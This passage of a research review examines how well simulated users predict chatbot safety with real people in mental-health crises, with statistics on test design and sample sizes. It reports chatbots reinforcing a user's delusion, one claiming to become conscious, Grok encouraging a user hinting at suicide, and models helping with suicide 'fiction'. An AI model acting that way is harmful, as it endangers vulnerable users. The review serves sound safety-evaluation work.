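Ten turns is short, since conversations in reported cases of delusions involving chatbots often ran to hundreds or thousands of exchanges. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) built a longer test in which a researcher, not an LLM, played the user for 116 turns. The user, "Lee", was a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The chatbot, an early version of GPT-5, went along with his belief, took the name Anima and said it was becoming conscious.

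The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models as if it were their own conversation and added a new message from Lee, such as one about his plan to stop his medication. Each model answered with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Human coders scored 195 answers for risk and safety, each from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written them.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 over the first 50 turns because the history gave it more reason for caution. The gap between the two models grew from 0.44 points on an opening message to 1.46 after 50 turns, so a test with only opening messages would have greatly understated the difference.

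Because Lee's transcript is fixed, every model faces the same case, which is the main advantage of a standardized patient. But Lee can't react to what the model says next. Another chatbot wrote "Anima's" half of the history, so the test measures whether a model can recover from bad replies, not whether it would have given them.

The study used one invented user and usually collected one answer per question. When the researchers asked Grok 4.1 Fast for five more answers to Lee's veiled message about suicide, four encouraged him and one hedged. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the script as less controlled than it could be because the researcher improvised Lee's lines in response to the chatbot. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that the study, like earlier simulated tests of delusion, didn't use any real user's chats.

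### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests

Anthropic also makes its models continue real conversations that have already gone wrong, which users shared as feedback. In its December 2025 account of its safeguards, it said that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time in this test, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. In its multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

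These figures don't establish that real users are harder to handle than scripted ones. The real conversations came from older models that had sometimes responded badly, so the newer model had to correct their mistakes as well as respond to real users.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. Each company chose its own conversations and its own definition of a good response, so these percentages don't show whose chatbot is safer. They are more useful for comparing versions of one company's model on the same test.

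### Comparing test results with people's results

None of these tests checks whether a chatbot that does well with simulated users does equally well with people. The best direct comparison so far comes from online shopping. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to work through customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing an order, with an agent based on GPT-4o.

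The researchers chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty. The agent had attempted each task five times with a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, and the researchers picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Its average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated users, compared with 45.2% with US participants.

That looks close, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those it had completed three times in five, it succeeded with 39.0% of people instead of 60%. To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

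calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of people's attempts at difficulty level *i*. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error comes from trying each task only five times with a simulated user. A task that failed all five times might have succeeded on a sixth attempt with the same simulated user. If every success rate had been equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after five failures would be 1/7, or about 14%, not zero. The gap on the hardest tasks would then be about 17 points instead of 31. The same correction only lowers the 60% group to 57%, so the simulated users still made those tasks look too easy.

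The simulated results also fitted some groups of people better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

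Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance.

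A safety test could have a similar gap. If a chatbot is worse at understanding hints about suicide in one dialect, and no simulated user writes in that dialect, the test will overstate how safe the chatbot is for people who do. Nobody has yet measured this for crisis conversations.

Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who relied on simulated failures could focus on improving the agent's accuracy when helping it handle confused customers mattered more.

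An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore appear to improve its agent by about nine percentage points just by switching the simulating model.

The closest evidence from medicine is a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who could use any method.

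Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, but the results didn't predict the failures they had seen with people. The human participants were imagining an illness, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would talk about a real one. It does show that a chatbot can have the right knowledge and still not help, because the outcome also depends on what users tell it and how they interpret its answer. Something similar could happen with a man who mentions only his insomnia.

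### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Before auditing how Ash behaved in real use, Stamatis and colleagues ran it and several general-purpose models through four published safety tests. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so those two could no longer show which model was safer. All four tests used prepared questions or scripted attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so the result is stronger evidence about fixed tests than about simulated users who respond.

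They then examined 20,000 real conversations. A judge model flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of those. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The classifier had therefore missed at least these 80, even though Slingshot had trained it on real usage data. In 77 of them, Ash still gave the user crisis resources.

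The chatbot can catch a risk that the classifier misses, as in the case of the user with the private code of symbols and colours. The coded messages never explicitly mentioned self-harm or suicide, but Ash had the user's earlier explanation of the code.

The classifier's sensitivity is unknown because nobody clinically reviewed its 456 hits. If every hit was correct, its 80 misses mean it caught 456 of 536 risky conversations among those the judge flagged, or 85% at most. If only half the hits were correct, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. Neither figure includes conversations that the judge missed.

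The study's headline failure rates also need careful interpretation. The 0.38% rate is the three conversations without crisis resources out of all 800 that the judge flagged, many of which contained no risk. Those three conversations are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed misses.

In the random sample of 600 conversations that clinicians read, all six users at risk received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of the conversations involved a risk, so even a system that never gave crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of them. Six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 39% among the people who needed help.

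Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot, which has an interest in Ash looking safe. They did publish the 80 misses, which make their classifier look worse.

The audit can't show whether tests with simulated users would have predicted these results, because the researchers didn't run any such tests on the full product. In the four published tests, Ash ran without its classifier or its banner. A fair comparison would require testing the complete app with simulated users and then auditing real conversations with the same version.

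### What a simulated test can prove

Safety researchers often argue that a simulated test can prove a failure exists, but can't show how common it is or that it never happens. This is mostly right, though each part needs some qualification.

When a chatbot encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication, it really has produced that reply, so it doesn't matter that a model wrote the user's messages, provided that a person could have written something similar. Simulated users don't always meet this condition. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a simulated user kept chatting while saying that they were calling a crisis line, then in an ambulance, then at the hospital. ChatGPT responded positively throughout. The researchers fairly count this as a failure to stay grounded in reality, but few real users would trigger it.

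The judge must also be right that the reply was harmful. In the VERA-MH study, when the judge and a clinician disagreed, it was most often because the judge rated a reply as having high potential for harm and the clinician rated it as best practice. Developers should therefore have someone read a flagged reply before counting it as a failure.

How common a failure is depends on two things:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of users of kind *k*) × (failure rate with users of kind *k*).

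The failure rate measured in a simulated test depends on the mix of users its designers chose. Suppose a chatbot fails with 2% of at-risk users who are open about their risk and 30% of those who are guarded. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 16%. If 80% of real at-risk users are guarded, the true rate is 24.4%.

Simulated tests could help to estimate a rate if only the shares were wrong, because a developer could estimate the shares from real data and reweight the test. But the second factor also has to be right, and the shopping study suggests that it often isn't. People and simulated users with the same task got different results from the same agent, and reweighting can't correct that.

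Showing that a failure is absent is harder still. If a test finds no failures in *n* independent conversations, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the 200 conversations that VERA-MH recommends, the limit is 1.5%, or somewhat more because each persona appears twice. That limit applies only to users like the simulated ones. If a share *m* of real users behave in ways that the simulator never produces, the test says nothing about them, and

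highest failure rate consistent with the test = *m* × 100% + (1 − *m*) × 3/*n*.

If *m* is 20% and *n* is 200, the result is 21.2%. Ten thousand simulated conversations without a failure would lower it only to about 20%.

Real conversations have limits of this kind too, as the six users in the Ash sample show. But unlike a set of simulated users, a random sample of real conversations includes unusual users in proportion to their numbers, so collecting more conversations narrows the uncertainty.

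The developer learned about the colour code from a real user, not a simulated one, but a simulated test can still show that a known failure is gone. If the developer adds the code to a set of personas and the next version of the classifier catches it every time, that is good evidence of a repair, at least for that code.

### When one model plays several parts

A simulated test detects a failure only if three things happen: the simulated user behaves in a way that the system handles badly, the system does handle it badly, and the judge notices. For a particular kind of hint about suicide,

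share of conversations with a detected failure = P(user gives the hint) × P(chatbot misses it) × P(judge notices the miss).

In an invented example, one test uses three unrelated models to play the user, the chatbot and the judge. A second test uses a single model for all three roles, and that model rarely associates a particular hint with suicide.

| | Unrelated models | One model in all three parts |
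|---|---|---|
| User gives the hint | 10% | 1% |
| Chatbot misses it | 50% | 90% |
| Judge notices the miss | 80% | 20% |
| **Conversations with a detected failure** | **4%** | **0.18%** |

The chatbot in the second test is much worse at recognizing the hint, but its measured failure rate is less than a twentieth of the other chatbot's.

SIM-VAIL came close to this arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the lowest concern score of the nine chatbots tested. It may well have been the safest, and human coders in the Lee study also rated a Claude model among the two safest. Still, the design can't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well partly because the same model played the users.

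Weilnhammer and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score all the conversations again, and the two judges' overall risk scores correlated at 0.9. This suggests the original judge's scores are reliable, although two judges can correlate highly even if one consistently scores one company's chatbot more leniently. The comparison doesn't test the simulated users, because both judges read the same conversations, and any hint that Claude left out when playing the users was missing for both.

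VERA-MH's validation study used a wider mix of models, with models from three companies as users and models from three companies as judges. When GPT-4o judged conversations with GPT-4o as the chatbot, its agreement with the clinicians (alpha 0.92) was higher than for the other chatbots, so there was no clear sign of favouritism. The study now recommends pooling the results of several judges.

Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that the models' gaps differ. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behaved more like one another than like real users, so three companies' models may all leave out the same people. Human judges can fix the problem in the last row of the table but not the one in the first, because they can't notice a failure that no simulated user provoked. When psychologists play the patients, as in MindGuard's test, they supply the hints themselves,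 but only hints that a psychologist would think of.

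## Grounding simulated users in real data and checking them

Simulated users lack behaviour that the persona writer didn't anticipate and the model doesn't generate on its own, so several research groups now build them from records of real people. Real symptom profiles make simulated patients more varied but contain nothing about how people chat. To simulate that, developers need real conversations, which they can summarize, replay or use to train a model.

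### Patterns from real chats

*Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (August 2026) describes a test of 77 model variants by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. The test included more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Judge models scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

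OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, the two companies scanned chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns instead of the conversations. Transluce adjusted its simulated users based on those patterns. It also released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, so other developers can use such information without reading anyone's chats.

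Patterns drawn from an automated scan of transcripts leave out some of what the transcripts contain. They might show that many users write short messages and many ask for help with a farewell note, but not whether the same people do both. The scan also finds only what its software recognizes, so a user who writes about self-harm in terms of colours and shapes would probably not affect the patterns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating proportions from such scans with caution and checking them by hand.

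Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of Transluce's simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The comparison is fair because all the models were tested with the same simulated users. But Transluce designed many of those users to be difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

The study also found that recent models did well when a user was obviously in crisis, but would still help with fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Tests with simpler personas would miss this weakness, because a simulated user who only confides in the chatbot never asks it for help with fiction.

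### Replaying real transcripts

*DelusionEval* uses 589 real conversation histories instead of simulated users. The histories come from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages. At each user message, the model being tested receives the real history up to that point and writes a reply. The researchers score the reply, discard it and return to the original transcript for the next user message.

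As with Lee's fixed transcript, the user can't react to the new model. The test can show whether a model responds to a hint by asking about suicide, but not what happens after it asks.

Replaying old transcripts is probably a better test of safety classifiers than of chatbots, because a classifier only reads the conversation. It gets the same messages it would have had at the time, unless its flags would have changed what the chatbot or the user did next.

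Every model in *DelusionEval* showed less harmful behaviour than the chatbots in the original transcripts, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. At least part of this improvement comes from how the transcripts were selected. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in five and researchers collect only the conversations where it did, all the original replies are harmful but only about 20% of the new ones will be. The original app may also have given the model instructions or memories that the replay lacked. Developers should therefore compare a new model's replies with GPT-4o's new replies, because almost any model would do better than the original ones.

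Real transcripts are also long enough to show problems that short simulations miss. *DelusionEval* reports that adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised one model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

But even large collections contain few crises. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported harm, and found 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or about one in 5,700 messages, including the chatbots'. Logs from people who reported harm are also a poor source of the odd but harmless conversations that cause false alarms.

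### Simulators built from real users

A model trained on real users' messages can resemble those users and still react to a new chatbot. Naous and colleagues trained one such model, UserLM-8b, on WildChat. When Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators, UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing tasks, although it is far smaller than the leading commercial models. But the comparison also used WildChat conversations, so UserLM-8b may have been trained on messages from some of the users it was compared with.

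Mehri and colleagues also mixed simulators by randomly choosing which of two models played each user. The table gives the JS divergence from real users, where lower is better.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |
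| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The gains are small, and some pairs did worse than the better model alone. The invented simulators from the earlier example show why. Among simulator A's users, 90% wrote detailed requests, compared with 20% of simulator B's and 35% of real users. These errors run in opposite directions, so an equal mixture partly cancels them. It gives 55%, and its JS divergence is 0.12, lower than A's 0.20 or B's 0.14. But both simulators had too few terse users, and mixing can't make up a shortfall they share, so the mixture has 17.5% instead of 60%.

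*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave a general-purpose model a profile of one real person at a time. GPT-4o read the conversations of 7,311 WildChat users and wrote up to 15 commands for imitating each user, with quotations from their messages. One command is to ask for more options when unsatisfied, and its examples include "share 10 more". The resulting 7,275 profiles also include details such as age and education, partly guessed from the conversations.

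The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users from 600 real conversations, with and without their profiles. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each simulated conversation matched the real one on five measures. Adding the profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. The user's technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. On the other four measures, which cover how people communicate, the average rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style remained the hardest to imitate, matching 26.2% of the time with profiles.

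The quotations seem to matter a good deal. The researchers removed any quotation from the conversation being tested so that the simulator couldn't copy its answers. This left some profiles with only commands, and writing style matched least often in the groups where that happened most. Without examples, models tend to exaggerate, and some hand-written instructions led them to add stage directions such as sniffling. This is awkward for crisis conversations because the quotations are also the most private part of the profile.

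*RealUserSim* also tested the profiles in τ-bench, where they lowered an agent's average success rate by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shopping tasks. Even with these profiles, the result depended on which model played the user, with changes ranging from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a newer method that learns the range of user types and generates new ones, so a simulated user no longer has to copy one real person.

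The best evidence that real data helps comes from an experiment on training chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to role-play a user, and another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. They then asked 283 people to talk to the assistants and choose the better one.

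People preferred the assistant trained with role-played users to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the WildChat simulator 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.9%). In automatic tests, adding personas to the role-playing model narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. A larger model helped only when it had been trained on real messages.

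Suh and colleagues trained assistants rather than classifiers, and they used everyday tasks. But they measured whether a system trained on simulated users works better for real ones, which is what a developer most wants to know. Researchers could run a similar experiment with safety classifiers by training the same classifier on several kinds of simulated user and testing each version on real crisis messages.

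### Training against a detector

A simulator trained on real messages can still become repetitive. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Slingshot AI, trained a Llama model on up to 160,000 user sessions to simulate users of the company's product, Ash. The model's vocabulary became more varied as the training set grew to 40,000 sessions, then less varied as it grew further, because the model learned common phrases and lost rare ones.

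To correct this, the researchers trained a second model as a detector of simulated users. It reads a session and estimates, after each user message, the probability that the user is real. Each message then earns a reward:

reward = log odds of "real" after the message − log odds of "real" before it.

Suppose the simulated Martin writes "not really" and the detector's estimate rises from 50% to 80%. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5), or 1.39. If he then thanks the chatbot warmly and the estimate falls to 40%, the reward for that message is −1.79. The simulator writes eight alternatives for the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, and the researchers train it to prefer the best alternative over the worst. They then train a new detector on the improved simulator and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

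The researchers tested the simulators by looking for faults in the chatbot's replies, such as dismissing what the user feels. GPT-5 found faults in 3.02% of messages to real users. The rate was 0.98–2.54% with models that were only prompted to play users, probably because these simulated users were too easy to please. Training the simulators on real sessions alone brought the rate to about 3.1–3.3%.

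Training against the detector was meant to do more than match the average. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between fault rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.528 before this training to 0.818 after two rounds, then fell to 0.781 after the third. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because there are only 14 versions, running from about 0 to 0.83 before training and from 0.51 to 0.94 after two rounds. The improvement is promising but uncertain, and it comes from a single training run. The faults also cover many kinds of bad reply, so the result doesn't show that the simulator hides suicidal thoughts as real users do.

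A detector that tries to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones is poor at revealing rare omissions. Suppose 1% of real sessions contain a sign of crisis that the simulator never produces, and the sessions are otherwise indistinguishable. A detector that uses this sign can identify those real sessions but must guess about the rest. On equal numbers of real and simulated sessions, its accuracy would be at most 50.5%. A developer could easily take this near-chance score as evidence that the simulator is realistic, even though it never produces the sign.

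### Modelling the patient's psychology

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built the simulated patients in *SimAI* from 516 published psychotherapy case reports, so they didn't need access to anyone's chats. For each patient, one model draws a network of causes. For example, anxiety might make someone avoid talking about their problems, which leaves them isolated and more anxious. A second model plays the patient using this network, with some of the links hidden at the start. The first model then tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation, and gives the performance a higher score the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

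Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed patients played by SimAI and three older simulators. SimAI's patients scored highest for authenticity, averaging 4.60 out of 5. One evaluator praised short, exhausted answers such as "Numb", which simulated patients in other studies rarely gave. But SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the best alternative's 4.47. Some of that inconsistency may be realistic, since real patients contradict themselves too.

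The hidden links are a sensible way to delay disclosure, but the conversation can bring them out, so they don't necessarily produce a patient who keeps denying suicidal thoughts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can match its network even if the network isn't true of real patients. They measured variety against other simulators, which can't show whether that variety is realistic.

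### Checks from standardized patient programmes

SP programmes have long had routines for keeping a portrayal close to its source. Under the ASPE standards that Lewis and colleagues published in 2017, programmes should base cases on authentic problems and check that portrayals are accurate and consistent. All of these practices can be applied to language models with small changes.

A persona writer can start from a case report, a survey respondent's answers or a consenting user's history, much as Barrows based his first case on a patient he knew about. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025), which tested coaching programs for sleep and diabetes, provides some evidence that this helps. Experts judged that synthetic users with specified health and behavioural attributes portrayed real users more accurately than generic ones did.

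A portrayal audit is just as easy to copy. The developer takes a few dozen transcripts, hides the personas, and asks clinicians how severe the user's risk is and how open the user is about it. If their answers don't match the personas, the instructions aren't working. In the validation study of VERA-MH, clinicians' ratings of openness matched the persona only about a third of the time.

When an SP fails an audit, trainers coach them or stop using them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, kept only 23 of their 32 recruits. When a simulated user fails, a developer can rewrite the persona or replace the model. Developers need to repeat the audit whenever they change the model, because the same persona can produce very different users in different models.

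A set of simulated users should include many unscripted remarks like the widow's, even though SP trainers cut them, as long as the remarks vary from user to user and resemble ones real people make.

### A checking procedure for developers

The studies suggest a short routine for any developer who has some real conversations to check against.

1. Set aside real conversations before building anything. Split them by user, so that nobody's messages are in both the training and the test data, and don't use the test conversations to write personas.
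2. Compare distributions. Have the simulator attempt the same tasks as the real users, then compare the two groups. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does this on eight dimensions, including length, emotion and feedback to the chatbot. Comparing two groups of real users gives the best result a simulator could hope for.
3. List the missing behaviours. Cluster the conversations as Mehri and colleagues did, and read those in clusters where real users are common and simulated ones rare. Search separately for behaviour too rare to form a cluster, such as lasting denial or private wording. Add personas for what is missing, and record any gaps that remain.
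4. Check reactions. Run the simulator with a deliberately bad chatbot and see whether it responds as people do. *ConvApparel* used this check on a shopping simulator that had trained only on good interactions, and found that it adapted to bad ones much as real users did.
5. Set the classifier's threshold on real traffic, with risky messages as rare as they are in use.
6. Audit a random sample after release, including conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

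The fifth step needs few real crises. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 messages at random from a service where 0.05% of messages are risky, so the sample contains about 50 risky messages. Reviewers can check one message in a thousand, so the developer sets the threshold to flag 100. If reviewers find that 40 of the flags are correct, the PPV is 40% and the false positive rate is 60 in 99,950, or about 0.06%.

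Nobody had to find the risky messages in advance, and no simulated user was involved. But the developer still doesn't know how many risky messages the classifier missed. The estimate of 50 relies on someone else's prevalence figure, and measuring sensitivity requires real cases found without the classifier.

### How many real cases are enough

Suppose a classifier misses a share *m* of real risk cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is

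(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the *m* that makes this chance 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*, the same limit as for simulated tests. A developer who wants to show that the classifier misses no more than 1% of cases therefore needs 300 real cases and no misses. Each miss makes the test more demanding:

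| Misses | Real cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

Current classifiers are unlikely to pass. MindGuard's reported false positive rates are based on it missing 10% of risky messages, and Ash's classifier appears to have missed at least 15% of the risky conversations that the judge flagged in the audit of 20,000 real conversations. Three hundred cases would still be useful for measuring miss rates. If a classifier missed 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 7% to 14%.

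Those cases should come from 300 different people. Messages from one person tend to resemble one another, so several of them count for less than the same number from strangers. If each person contributes *k* cases and *r* is the correlation between the results for one person's cases,

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

*DelusionEval*'s 589 histories come from 18 people, or about 33 each. Even if histories from the same person were only modestly correlated, at 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 140 independent histories.

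If 1% of conversations involve a risk, as in the random sample from Ash, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find 300 cases. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. If 0.05% of messages are risky, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, they would have to read about 600,000 messages.

A judge model can narrow the search, but someone has to check what it leaves out. Suppose it selects 600 of the 30,000 conversations for clinicians to read, and they also read a random 600 of the other 29,400 and find no risk in that sample. By the same rule, up to 0.5% of the 29,400 could still be risky, which is 147 conversations, or about half the number expected in the whole set. To lower that limit to 15, the clinicians would have to read about 5,900 of the 29,400 and still find no risk. A developer should therefore be wary of a miss rate based only on conversations that another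 model selected.

### Privacy and consent

Most developers can't simply collect all these cases, because people in crisis tell chatbots things they may have told nobody else. Moore and colleagues argue that companies should still share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also want borderline cases included, since these could reveal early warning signs. Their argument is strong because companies otherwise hold the only evidence of whether their own safeguards work.

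Removing names doesn't make a story anonymous. Someone who knows about Martin's redundancy and his record collection might recognize him. Zhu and colleagues at Slingshot had their users' explicit consent and removed personal details, but still concluded that they couldn't share the data. Training a simulator on such conversations doesn't fully solve the problem either, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a convincing simulator could help someone train a chatbot to manipulate vulnerable people or keep them talking.

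Collecting the data might also change what people write. If users learn that strangers may read their chats, some will probably become more guarded, just as therapy clients do when they fear hospitalization, and the classifier will have less to detect.

Asking permission respects users but distorts the sample. In an invented group of 1,000 people at risk, 800 are guarded and 200 are open. If half of the open users but only a tenth of the guarded users agree to share their chats, the researchers get 100 open users and 80 guarded ones. Guarded users are then 44% of the sample, though they are 80% of the people at risk. If guarded users are harder to detect, the classifier will look better than it is.

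Simulation avoids much of this and lets researchers repeat the same conversation with every model without putting anyone in danger, which is a good reason to use it for training data and early tests. A developer with only a little consented data should probably save it for the final test. A few hundred real cases can give a useful estimate of how often a classifier misses people, whereas the Ash simulator used 160,000 sessions. The test cases could also stay in secure storage while a trusted third party, of the kind that participants in the Partnership on AI's workshop wanted, runs each company's classifier on them and sends back only the scores.
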